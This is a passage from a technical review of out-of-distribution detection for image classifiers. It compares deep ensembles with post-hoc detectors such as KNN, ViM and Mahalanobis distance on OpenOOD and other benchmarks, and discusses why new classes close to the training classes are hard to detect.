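The ensemble scored higher on far-OOD than on near-OOD for MNIST (by 3.3 points) and CIFAR-10 (by 2.6), but lower for CIFAR-100 (by 2.0). MSP on a single network showed the same pattern, scoring higher on far-OOD for MNIST (by 7.0) and CIFAR-10 (by 2.7) and lower for CIFAR-100 (by 2.5). The direction of the gap therefore seems to come from the datasets and is weak evidence about ensembles in particular.

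The ensemble's rank looks quite different. The next table counts every method with a score, including those that change how the network is trained:

| Training classes | Near-OOD rank | Far-OOD rank | Post-hoc detectors ahead on near-OOD | Post-hoc detectors ahead on far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3rd of 30 | joint 3rd of 30 | Mahalanobis, KNN | Gram |
| CIFAR-10 | 4th of 33 | 5th of 33 | none | none |
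| CIFAR-100 | 1st of 33 | 9th of 33 | none | ViM, KNN, temperature scaling |

On CIFAR-100, the ensemble ranked first in the table at detecting new classes that resemble the training classes (near-OOD), but eight methods beat it at detecting digits, patterns and scenery (far-OOD). This ranking is the reverse of the common claim.

On CIFAR-10, every method that beat the ensemble changes the training. UDG trains on sample OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two near-OOD test sets, so its near-OOD lead of 1.3 points is weak evidence of better detection. The other methods were PixMix, which blends training images with patterned images such as fractals; LogitNorm, which stops the network from lowering its loss just by making its logits larger; and G-ODIN, which was ahead only on far-OOD.

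Then there is the gain over MSP. Since 100% minus the AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order, the gain can also be expressed as the share of those errors that the ensemble removes:

| Training classes | Near gain, points | Far gain, points | Near errors removed | Far errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.6 | 0.9 | 54% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 28% | 35% |
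| CIFAR-100 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 13% | 14% |

On the two CIFAR benchmarks, the ensemble gained about as much on near-OOD as on far-OOD. On MNIST, the near-OOD gain appears much larger, but MSP already scored 98.5% on far-OOD, so the ensemble could add at most 1.5 points there. In all three cases, the ensemble removed a slightly larger share of MSP's errors on far-OOD than on near-OOD. These figures support the claim about gains only in this form, and the differences are small.

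On CIFAR-100, the results of KNN and ViM relative to MSP differ much more between near-OOD and far-OOD than the ensemble's do. KNN was 0.2 points behind MSP on near-OOD and 4.6 points ahead on far-OOD, and ViM was 5.2 behind and 4.8 ahead. The ensemble's gain was slightly larger on far-OOD than on near-OOD, but it fell to ninth on far-OOD because detectors like these gained more there.

The 2022 energy figures for CIFAR-100 may well reflect a faulty run. They are about ten points below those for the largest logit, though the two methods usually rank images nearly the same way. In version 1.5, energy got 80.9% and 79.8% on that benchmark. The ensemble would be ahead of energy either way.

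### Held-out classes from the same dataset

The same table includes a stricter test of closeness, which Yang and colleagues file under open-set recognition. They train a network on some classes of a dataset and test whether it can detect the rest. As in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, a detector can't rely on style. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Method | MNIST, 6 of 10 classes | CIFAR-10, 6 of 10 | CIFAR-100, 50 of 100 | Tiny ImageNet, 20 of 200 | Average |
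|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 97.2 | 87.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |
| KNN | 97.5 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| Energy | 98.1 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 75.6 | 85.3 |
| MSP | 96.2 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 83.9 |

The ensemble had the highest average of the 22 methods with scores on these tests. It came second on every test except MNIST, where five post-hoc detectors did better. PixMix came first on CIFAR-10, KNN on CIFAR-100, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, on Tiny ImageNet.

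This comparison should reveal any weakness ensembles have on close classes relative to other detectors. They lead KNN, but by only 0.6 points on average, and their 76.0% on Tiny ImageNet is poor for any practical purpose.

### How far to trust one run

Yang and colleagues name the main weakness of their results themselves: they ran each method once. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, trained ordinary five-member ensembles as a baseline for their own method, following OpenOOD's setup, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. The ± figures are standard deviations:

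| Training classes | Yang and colleagues, one run | Dereka and colleagues, near-OOD | Dereka and colleagues, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 / 99.4 | 92.45 ± 0.60 | 98.34 ± 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 / 93.2 | 91.07 ± 0.17 | 93.55 ± 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 / 80.7 | 82.55 ± 0.51 | 80.61 ± 0.51 |

The CIFAR results hold up well. The two studies may have used slightly different far-OOD sets, since Dereka and colleagues also work with ImageNet-200, which belongs to version 1.5. If they did use version 1.5, the ensemble should be compared with the single-network results reported there. In that comparison, it gained 3.0 points over MSP on near-OOD and 2.8 on far-OOD for CIFAR-10, and 2.3 and 2.8 for CIFAR-100. KNN, ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance again beat the ensemble on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, by one to two points, but no post-hoc detector beat the ensemble on its near-OOD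 sets.

The spread between seeds also shows which differences in rank are meaningful. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the ensemble beat the runner-up, which scores inputs by their largest logit, by 1.7 points, more than three standard deviations across seeds. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and KNN were nearly tied, with the ensemble ahead by 0.1 points on near-OOD and 0.4 on far-OOD.

On MNIST, however, the repeated ensembles scored 3.65 points lower on near-OOD than the single run, a gap of about six standard deviations. At 92.45%, the ensemble would be less than one point ahead of MSP and behind five post-hoc detectors. The training schedules differed (50 passes through the data against OpenOOD's usual 100), which may explain part of the gap, but I would still put little weight on the single run's large MNIST gain.

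### Which score the ensemble used

Yang and colleagues' article doesn't state how many members its ensemble had, but the running times suggest five. The ensemble took 15,380 seconds on CIFAR-100, almost exactly five times the 3,086 seconds for Mixup, which trains a single network of the same design.

The article also doesn't state which score the ensemble used, and the choice could affect its rank. Dereka and colleagues define two natural options. One is the MSP of the averaged probabilities. The other averages the logits and takes the largest:

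U(x) = max_k (1/M) Σ_m v_mk

where v_mk is member m's logit for class k.

Suppose two members of a cat-and-dog ensemble give an image the logits (8, 0) and (0, 8), so each is almost certain but they disagree. The averaged probabilities are 50% and 50%, so MSP flags the image as strongly as possible. The averaged logits are (4, 4), with a maximum of 4. The maximum would also be 4 if both members had given (4, 0), agreeing on cat with 98% probability, so the logit score doesn't distinguish these two cases. It would be lower, at 1, for an image on which both members gave small logits such as (1, 1), whereas MSP would be 50% for both that image and the one they disagreed on.

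When Xia and Bouganis averaged the energy score over their ensemble, it did better than ensemble entropy on most distant images but worse on the closest classes. An ensemble with a logit-based score might therefore move up OpenOOD's far-OOD ranking and down its near-OOD ranking.

Ranking ensembles against post-hoc detectors is a little artificial, because an ensemble is a way of training networks and a post-hoc detector is a way of scoring them. One could compute KNN or ViM scores for every ensemble member and average them. Yang and colleagues note that trained models and post-hoc methods can generally be combined, but their table doesn't include an ensemble with KNN. Such tests have become easier to run with *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a software library that supports deep ensembles, offers several detection scores (including maximum probability, maximum logit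 and entropy) and uses OpenOOD's exact validation and test splits.

### ImageNet

Yang and colleagues left out every method that needs training on ImageNet, including the ensemble, because of the computation required. Dereka and colleagues report that a five-member ResNet-50 ensemble on ImageNet-1K got 75.02% on near-OOD and 82.72% on far-OOD. Both scores are lower than those of a single pretrained ResNet-50 with MSP in OpenOOD v1.5, which got 76.02% and 85.23%.

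But this may not have been a deep ensemble in the usual sense. Its members misclassified 25.41% of the test images on average and the ensemble misclassified 24.84%, an improvement of 0.57 points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gained three points with five networks on the same task. The correlation between members was 93.65% on ImageNet, compared with 62.90% on CIFAR-100 and 58.85% on CIFAR-10. The initial learning rate was 0.001, a hundredth of what Dereka and colleagues used for the smaller datasets, and training lasted only 30 passes. This suggests that the members started from the same pretrained weights and had little chance to diverge. Averaging five near-copies can't remove much noise, so this result is not good evidence about separately trained networks.

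Ensembles beat a single network's MSP or entropy by about 1.4 to 3.7 points on CIFAR and on Xia and Bouganis's 200 ImageNet classes. As a rough projection, adding those gains to the MSP scores of version 1.5's ResNet-50 would give an ensemble between 77.4% and 79.7% on near-OOD and between 86.6% and 88.9% on far-OOD. ASH, the best detector on that network, got 78.17% and 95.74%. The ensemble would then compete for first place on near-OOD and finish well behind on far-OOD, as it did on CIFAR-100. This assumes that the gains carry over to 1,000 classes, which they may not.

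Researchers could fill part of the gap without training new networks. OpenOOD provides ResNet-18 networks from three training runs for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and averaging the three networks' predictions for each dataset would give a three-member ensemble. For ImageNet-1K, it provides only one ResNet-50 with standard training.

### Five trainings against one

Yang and colleagues report that the ensemble took more than four hours on CIFAR-100, while KNN took 85 seconds and ViM took 56. These times exclude training the network that the post-hoc detectors use. If a suitable network already exists, the ensemble takes about 180 times as long as KNN. If someone has to train one first, which takes a fifth of the ensemble's time, the ratio falls to about five.

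Some methods beat the ensemble on some benchmarks with less computing time. PixMix trained one network in 4,537 seconds, less than a third of the ensemble's time, and beat the ensemble by 2.5 points on both CIFAR-10 groups and by 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, PixMix reached only 79.6%, slightly worse than MSP. No method matched the ensemble there, however long it ran, although scoring by the largest logit came within 1.7 points in 57 seconds.

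Some post-hoc detectors were tuned for detection, an advantage that doesn't appear in the times. For each method with a setting to choose, Yang and colleagues tried five common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data, which included OOD images. Temperature scaling, which beat the ensemble by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 far-OOD, has such a setting, but an ensemble has no comparable one to tune for detection.

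Smaller ensembles keep most of the benefit. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* compares one, three and five separately trained networks on satellite images. With a spiking transformer and MSP as the score, AUROC on one test set rose from 89.53% with one network to 94.05% with three and 94.84% with five. Across two architectures and two test sets, three networks gave between 80% and 85% of the gain from five.

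That is about what simple noise reduction predicts. Averaging three members removes 2/3 of the variance of their independent noise and averaging five removes 4/5, so three members remove 83% as much as five. AUROC doesn't rise in exact proportion to the variance removed, but the agreement supports the view that an ensemble works by averaging several noisy detectors.

*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia, 2023) reduces test-time compute in another way. Detection needs only a yes or no for each image, and the other networks would rarely change that answer when the first network's score is far from the threshold. The cascade therefore passes on to the other networks only the images whose scores fall in a window around the threshold.

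Xia reports how much computation a cascade saves on a related task, in which a classifier may decline to answer. A cascade of EfficientNet-B2 networks answered about as many images at a 5% error rate as a single, larger EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the arithmetic operations. However, a cascade doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

### Is it only accuracy?

The ensemble classified 80.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and the single network behind MSP, KNN and ViM classified 77.1%. This difference matters because better classifiers tend to be better detectors. Vaze and colleagues took this position in the title of their 2022 paper, *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need*. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, 2025) summarises earlier work that found the correlation. The assumption is that a network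 that separates the known classes more cleanly will also separate them from unknown ones. Ensembles are one way to improve classification, but according to Xiong data augmentation is the most effective.

How much of the ensemble's gain could accuracy explain? Let a be the accuracy, A_c the AUROC for telling OOD images from correctly classified ID images, and A_w the AUROC for telling them from misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the weighted average

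A = a × A_c + (1 − a) × A_w

If the ensemble only corrected some misclassifications and left A_c and A_w unchanged, A would rise by the gain in accuracy times (A_c − A_w). Misclassified images usually have low confidence, so suppose MSP separates them from near-OOD images no better than chance, which makes A_w 50%. For A to be 80.1%, A_c must then be about 89%. The ensemble's 3.4-point gain in accuracy would raise A by 0.034 × 39, or 1.3 points, which is half of the actual 2.6-point rise.

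Other methods in the OpenOOD table give a second estimate. Mixup raised accuracy by 1.6 points and near-OOD AUROC by 0.4. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy by 2.1 points and AUROC by 0.6. At that rate, a 3.4-point gain in accuracy would add about 0.9 points of AUROC, a third of the ensemble's AUROC gain. Neither estimate is firm, because the first depends on a guess about A_w and the second on single runs of two methods that also change how confident a network is. On CIFAR-10, Mixup made near-OOD detection worse. Accuracy probably accounts for a good part of the ensemble's near-OOD gain, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

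Accuracy explains the far-OOD ranking much less well than the near-OOD ranking. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, KNN and ViM beat MSP by more than four points using the same network. PixMix, whose network matched MSP's 77.1% accuracy, beat MSP by 7.9 points.

Someone choosing a system has no reason to discount an ensemble's better detection because it comes with higher accuracy, since they get both. But testing the theoretical claim that disagreement among members provides information a single network can't requires comparing the ensemble with one larger network of the same accuracy.

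In 2022, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues plotted performance on shifted images against performance on ordinary test images for single networks and ensembles. Both followed the same relationship for accuracy, log loss, Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) and calibration error. They didn't dispute that an ensemble beats its own members. But by this account, a single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary images should match it on shifted ones too, so the differences among members bring no extra robustness.

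These four measures all concern how well a network classifies known classes under covariate shift, so a network could match an ensemble on all of them and still be worse at flagging new classes. Xia found that ensembles and cascades improved results on OOD data more reliably than scaling up a single network did. The two findings are compatible if larger networks help with detection on only some datasets, while averaging helps a little on almost all of them. Xia and Bouganis's results are consistent with this, since averaging improved both entropy and energy on all nine OOD sets.

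### Satellite images and small training sets

The spiking-network study from 2026 also compares a five-member ensemble with Mahalanobis distance on a single network. The networks learned the land-cover classes of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and the OOD images came from UCM and AID, two other collections of overhead images. The ensemble used MSP. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Method | Transformer, UCM | Transformer, AID | ResNet, UCM | ResNet, AID |
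|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, MSP | 89.53 | 90.57 | 88.96 | 90.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.09 | 95.16 | 83.43 | 77.67 |
| Five-member ensemble | 94.84 | 95.41 | 91.84 | 92.79 |

On the transformer, Mahalanobis distance matched the ensemble using a fifth as many networks. Their scores differed by about a quarter of a point, less than the variation in Mahalanobis scores between training runs. On the ResNet, Mahalanobis distance did worse than even single-network MSP, by more than 12 points on AID. The ensemble improved on MSP in all four cases, by 2.8 to 5.3 points.

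Mahalanobis distance was also inconsistent in the original OpenOOD, where it was the best method on MNIST near-OOD but close to guessing on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. The practical case for an ensemble may rest more on its consistency than on its best results. Someone who can't test a detector in advance on the right kind of OOD images has reason to prefer a method that rarely does badly.

The study also has a near set and a far set. It doesn't report Mahalanobis distance on them, but it does report a last-layer Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty in one network's final layer. With disagreement as the score for both methods, the ensemble led by 3.2 points on the near set and 3.8 on the far set with the transformer, and by 2.2 and 3.6 with the ResNet. This slightly supports the common claim. However, the near set's classes overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's, so some near-set images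 may show familiar land cover in unfamiliar places.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested a method similar to a deep ensemble. They used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights, and averaged the predictions of 500 networks drawn from that distribution. Because these networks all come from one training run, they may differ less than separately trained ensemble members would.

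The CIFAR-10 experiment started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and used only 5,000 training images. Averaging raised the AUROC of entropy from 82.72% to 83.37% on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. On the three far-OOD sets (SVHN, Places365 and Textures), it added 0.28, 0.95 and 1.09 points. The gains were larger for the largest logit, at 1.94 points on CIFAR-100 and between 1.58 and 2.32 points on the far-OOD sets. As in OpenOOD, the gain over a single network was about the same for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

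In their MNIST experiments, averaging helped less as the training set grew. It improved the AUROC of entropy by a mean of 39 points across four OOD sets with 500 training digits, 18.5 points with 1,000, and 16 points with 5,000. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about which network is right should shrink in this way as data accumulates. The 39-point gain exaggerates the trend, because the single network trained on 500 digits did far worse than guessing on one of the four sets, with an AUROC of 14.5%. That network also classified 84.2% of digits correctly, compared with 92.6% for the Bayesian network, so accuracy is a confound here too.

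## Why new classes close to the training classes are hard to detect

Suppose a network trained to tell cats from trucks is given a picture of a leopard. To separate the two training classes, the network only has to detect fur, whiskers and eyes for cats, and wheels, windows and straight edges for trucks. The leopard also has fur, whiskers and eyes, so the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence. Its rosettes and heavier build distinguish it from a cat, but they don't help to tell cats from trucks, so training does little to make the network represent them.

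A second network with different random starting weights will probably learn much the same features, because it trains on the same labels. Given an image of a new class that resembles cats, five members might assign "cat" probabilities of 97%, 95%, 98%, 96% and 99%. The ensemble's average is 97%, about as confident as a typical member, and the disagreement is only 0.004. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this confident confusion of a new class with a similar known one the "familiarity trap".

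In nearly the same experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A new class is hard to detect when it activates the features that separate the known classes. Classes that look like the known ones usually do this, but some that look very different do too. For example, a smaller network trained only on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs looked the same as its confidence on real trucks.

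This difficulty also affects single models. If leopards and cats produce the same distribution of features, every score computed from those features, including energy, Mahalanobis distance and feature norm, has an AUROC of 50%. An ensemble can tell them apart only if its members learn different features.

### What averaging can remove

The limits of averaging follow from a short calculation. Let each of M members give an image a score with an error of variance σ², and let the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

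Var = (1/M²) × (Mσ² + M(M − 1)rσ²) = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

The second term shrinks as members are added, while the first doesn't depend on M at all. This is the share of the original variance that remains:

| Correlation r | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 95.3% | 95% |

Averaging also leaves any constant error untouched. If every member scores leopards too low by the same amount, so does the ensemble.

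By the earlier estimates, noise makes up 16% of the score variance of Xia and Bouganis's ensemble on Near-ImageNet-200 and 21% on iNaturalist, which gives r values of about 0.84 and 0.79. At those values, making the ensemble infinitely large would raise the AUROC of average entropy from 79.75% to only about 80.2% on Near-ImageNet-200, and from 91.67% to about 92.2% on iNaturalist.

Part of the difficulty affects all detectors, and averaging can't remove it. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a single network's OOD scores were on average about 1.1 standard deviations above its ID scores on Near-ImageNet-200 and 1.8 on iNaturalist. Averaging the members' scores narrows the spread but doesn't move the two means further apart. To match the single network's iNaturalist AUROC on the near classes, an ensemble would have to remove about 62% of the variance, but averaging could remove only 16%.

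The near classes were harder mainly because their scores were closer to the ID scores to begin with. The members' errors were perhaps slightly more correlated on these classes, as the shared-features explanation predicts, but the difference is small. The correlations are also inferred from the AUROC gains, so they aren't a separate test of the explanation. A direct test would change which features the members share and measure how their errors change.

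### Familiar images that look uncertain

Detection also depends on the ID images. A photograph of a cat sitting in the cab of a truck could reasonably get either label, and every member might assign about 55% to "cat" and the rest to "truck". The entropy is then 0.69, compared with 0.13 for the leopard at 97%. The ID photograph therefore ranks as more suspect than the leopard, and adding members that also split their probability between cat and truck won't change the order.

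Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet. They used human annotations to find test images that fit more than one label, and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the manually curated set of new classes. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. The multi-label images had much higher average uncertainty than other ID images in ResNets, vision transformers and a very large transformer pretrained on internet images.

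A few thousand ambiguous ID images hurt near-OOD detection more than far-OOD detection if far-OOD images usually get much higher uncertainty than near-OOD images, because the far-OOD scores then lie well above those of the ambiguous images. The comparison selects a difficult group of ID images without changing anything, so it shows that the overlap exists but not how much of the near-OOD error it causes.

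Disagreement among the ensemble members would be low for the cat in the truck, but also for the leopard.

Confident mistakes also occur on images that benchmarks count as far-OOD. Li and colleagues found that all the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing on the "striped" class of Textures. They attribute this to overconfidence, but contamination may explain part of the result, because some of the striped images show zebras and a confident prediction of "zebra" is correct for those.

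### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on the logits succeed mainly by registering that familiar features are missing, rather than by registering anything new in the image. This would also explain why new classes are harder to detect when they are close to the training classes.

Suppose the "cat" logit is the sum of three feature activations, and a typical cat scores 3 each on fur, whiskers and pointed ears, for a total of 9. A leopard might score 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 7, and a bowl of soup might total 1. If the truck logit is low for all three images, the largest logit is strong evidence that the soup belongs to a new class, but only weak evidence that the leopard does. The leopard's rosettes don't affect the logit because no feature responds to them.

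Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. An image of a known class had about 10 features with an activation above 1, and an image of a new class had about 6. This fits earlier findings that feature vectors tend to be shorter for new classes, and suggests that they are shorter because fewer features are strongly active.

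They then asked whether the missing features describe the object or its background. They used images from PASCAL VOC, where each object has a hand-drawn outline, and added training images from ImageNet. They trained the network on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and used seven others, including cats and buses, as the new classes. For each image, they made a copy with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged. A feature that became less active after blurring must depend on the object.

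For each new-class image, the researchers compared every feature's contribution to the maximum logit with its usual contribution for that class. In the image with the smallest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for a drop of 6.23. Features that count against the class and are normally inactive when the object is present accounted for another 1.11, and all other features for 0.18. Across all 857 new-class images, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. This breakdown fits the hypothesis but does not test it by intervention.

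Three further experiments tested predictions:

| Prediction | Result (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| The largest logit will beat Mahalanobis distance | 75.7% against 54.0% on CIFAR-100, and ahead on all five tests |
| Hiding a known object will make it look new | Falls from 67.1% to 54.0% when the known objects are blurred |
| Training on extra classes will improve detection | Rises from 75.7% to 88.6% on CIFAR-100 |

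The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is the weakest of the three. It was based on the fact that Mahalanobis distance uses one scaling of the features for all classes, while each logit weighs the features relevant to its own class. But Müller and Hein's normalisation suggests that much of the trouble with Mahalanobis distance comes from variation in the length of the feature vectors, and on some pretrained transformers Mahalanobis distance beats scores based on the logits.

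The blurring experiment changes only the object in each image, so it shows that removing familiar features is enough to make a known object look new. However, a dog-shaped blur is also unusual in a photograph, so a detector that responded to novelty might flag it too.

Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with extra classes is the most relevant to near-OOD detection. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as new, then trained one network on the known classes and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. With both networks, they scored each image by its largest logit among the ten known classes. Training on the extra classes raised the AUROC by an average of 12.9 points over five random choices of classes. In the leopard example, this corresponds to also training the network on tigers and dogs, so that it has to learn what distinguishes cats from other furry animals.

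That gain is about five times the 2.6-point gain of OpenOOD's deep ensemble over a single network on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, but the tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The second network was also trained on nine times as many images, and some of the 80 extra classes may have been closely related to the new ones. The experiment supports the view that better features help, but it does not isolate which property of the extra data was responsible.

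Even when the network was trained on 90 classes, new classes activated fewer features than known ones, and Mahalanobis distance scored only 58.8%. Dietterich and Guyer take this as a sign that the network was still detecting the absence of familiar features. They expect ensembles to bring only modest gains unless the members learn different representations. They didn't test this prediction, but the gains of 1.4 to 3.7 points reported for ordinary ensembles are consistent with it.

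Detecting familiarity can also fail when a new object appears beside a familiar one. If a network was trained on trucks but not leopards, and a photograph shows both, the truck activates all its usual features, the truck logit is high, and the detector misses the leopard. One suggested remedy is to locate each object first and score the objects separately.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, try to create the missing gap in familiarity during training. They mix the features of two known classes to stand in for new classes, and train the network to give these mixtures shorter feature vectors. They report better results than earlier post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The method assumes that close new classes lie between known ones in feature space. That may hold when there are many classes, but a mixture of cat and truck is a poor stand-in for a leopard.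 In the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs fell in the same region of feature space as the cats.

### Pretraining as a test of the features

If poor features are the bottleneck, a network with richer features should detect close classes much better with the same simple score. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a task on which the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. The table gives percentages:

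| Network | Type | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | ResNet | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT R101x3 | larger ResNet | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| R50 + ViT-B/16 | ResNet and transformer | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | neither | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |

The best single network reached 96.23%, eleven points above the earlier best. No ordinary ensemble in the earlier comparisons improved near-OOD detection by nearly as much. Classification accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain, since the larger ResNet classified slightly better than ViT-B/16 but detected the new classes less well.

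Pretraining alone doesn't explain the result either. The smaller ResNet had the same kind of pretraining but got 81.71%, below the earlier best. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps transformers and the MLP-Mixer more than it helps ResNets. Their comparison changes the architecture and the features together, so it tests the network as a whole.

Labels in pretraining helped. With Mahalanobis distance, a ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels got 88.78%, while one pretrained with labels, and stopped early so that its accuracy was about the same, got 93.05%. The network pretrained without labels still beat the earlier best.

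ImageNet-21K contains cats, dogs, trucks and other things that CIFAR-10 shows, so pretraining had already covered many of the "new" classes. This fits the explanation, because training on images of leopards gives a network features for leopards. It also means that the 96% may not hold for classes missing from the pretraining data. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, rose sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy barely changed.

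The published figure of 95.53% is also close to the best case. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment five times. The best run got 95.23% with Mahalanobis distance, but the mean was 91.13%, with a standard deviation of 7.86 points. Results varied much less in the opposite direction, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, where the mean was 97.99% and the standard deviation was 0.31 points. The mean for CIFAR-100 is still well above 85%, but a single run could be much worse.

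For comparison, Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%. They looked for images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is easier than remembering all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and they don't claim that 96% is the best people can do.

The same idea worked on DNA, where a classifier learned ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and had to detect classes discovered after 2016. Pretraining a transformer to fill in masked letters of the sequences raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance to 77.49%, from 64.75% with an older convolutional network. The older network's AUROC for a new class had no correlation with the class's genetic distance from the known ones, whereas the pretrained transformer detected more distant bacteria more easily. Genetic distance therefore affected the score only when the features captured it. The pretraining data included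 unlabelled sequences from other unknown bacteria, but not from the classes used in the final test.

### Features that exist but go unused

A network's features may distinguish cats from leopards even if its detector doesn't use that information. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the detection error this explains. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on other images from the same sets. They attribute the oracle's errors to information missing from the features and call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better on the same features. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error (100% minus its AUROC) was still more than 5% with the largest pretrained transformer they tested.

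The ordinary detectors did clearly worse than the oracle. Using the OOD images to choose how many of the main directions in feature space to keep improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the smaller transformers, this closed most of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing them required knowing what kind of OOD images to expect.

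Fort and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. They trained a simple classifier on the features of the network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, adding one labelled image of each CIFAR-10 class. The AUROC rose to 98.70%, and to 99.46% with ten images per class. The features could already separate the new classes almost perfectly, and the classifier needed only a few labelled examples to learn how to use them.

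Adding class names alone improved detection with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.49%. When the list also included the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was 94.68%. The image features were the same with both lists, and CLIP received no example images from either dataset for the task.

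A new class can be hard to detect even when a network has the features to recognize it. Suppose a network is shown a leopard. If the only options are "cat" and "truck", it has to choose "cat", but if "leopard" is also an option, it can use what it already represents about leopards. A small network trained only on cats and trucks may lack those features. A large pretrained network often has them, but the detector has no information about which ones matter.

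### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that ReLU networks, a common kind of network, make confident predictions on inputs that are far enough from the training data. This contradicts the second half of the common intuition, that distant inputs should be easy to detect because a network should be unsure about them.

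A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. A network built from such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input:

v_k(x) = a_k·x + b_k

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the gap between two logits is

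v_j(αx) − v_k(αx) = α(a_j − a_k)·x + (b_j − b_k)

and it grows in proportion to α unless the two slopes happen to be equal. If the cat logit gains on the truck logit by 0.3 for each unit of α, and the constants are equal, the probability of "cat" is 95.3% at α = 10, 99.75% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 30. In almost every direction, the network becomes completely certain of some class. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which is a mild condition.

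The energy score fails in the same way when the largest logit grows, because the input then looks more familiar. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that networks with radial basis functions, whose units respond only near stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

The theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately, so it doesn't determine how confident the ensemble is. Far enough from the training data, each member gives nearly 100% to one class, and the average reflects how many members chose each class. If five members split three to two, the ensemble entropy is about 0.67 nats, and almost all of it comes from disagreement. If all five choose "cat", the ensemble is as certain as its members. Disagreement ought to be most useful this far from the training data, but only if the members choose different classes.

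Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so real images can't move infinitely far away and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with images of random noise. They multiplied the pixel values until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the values back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

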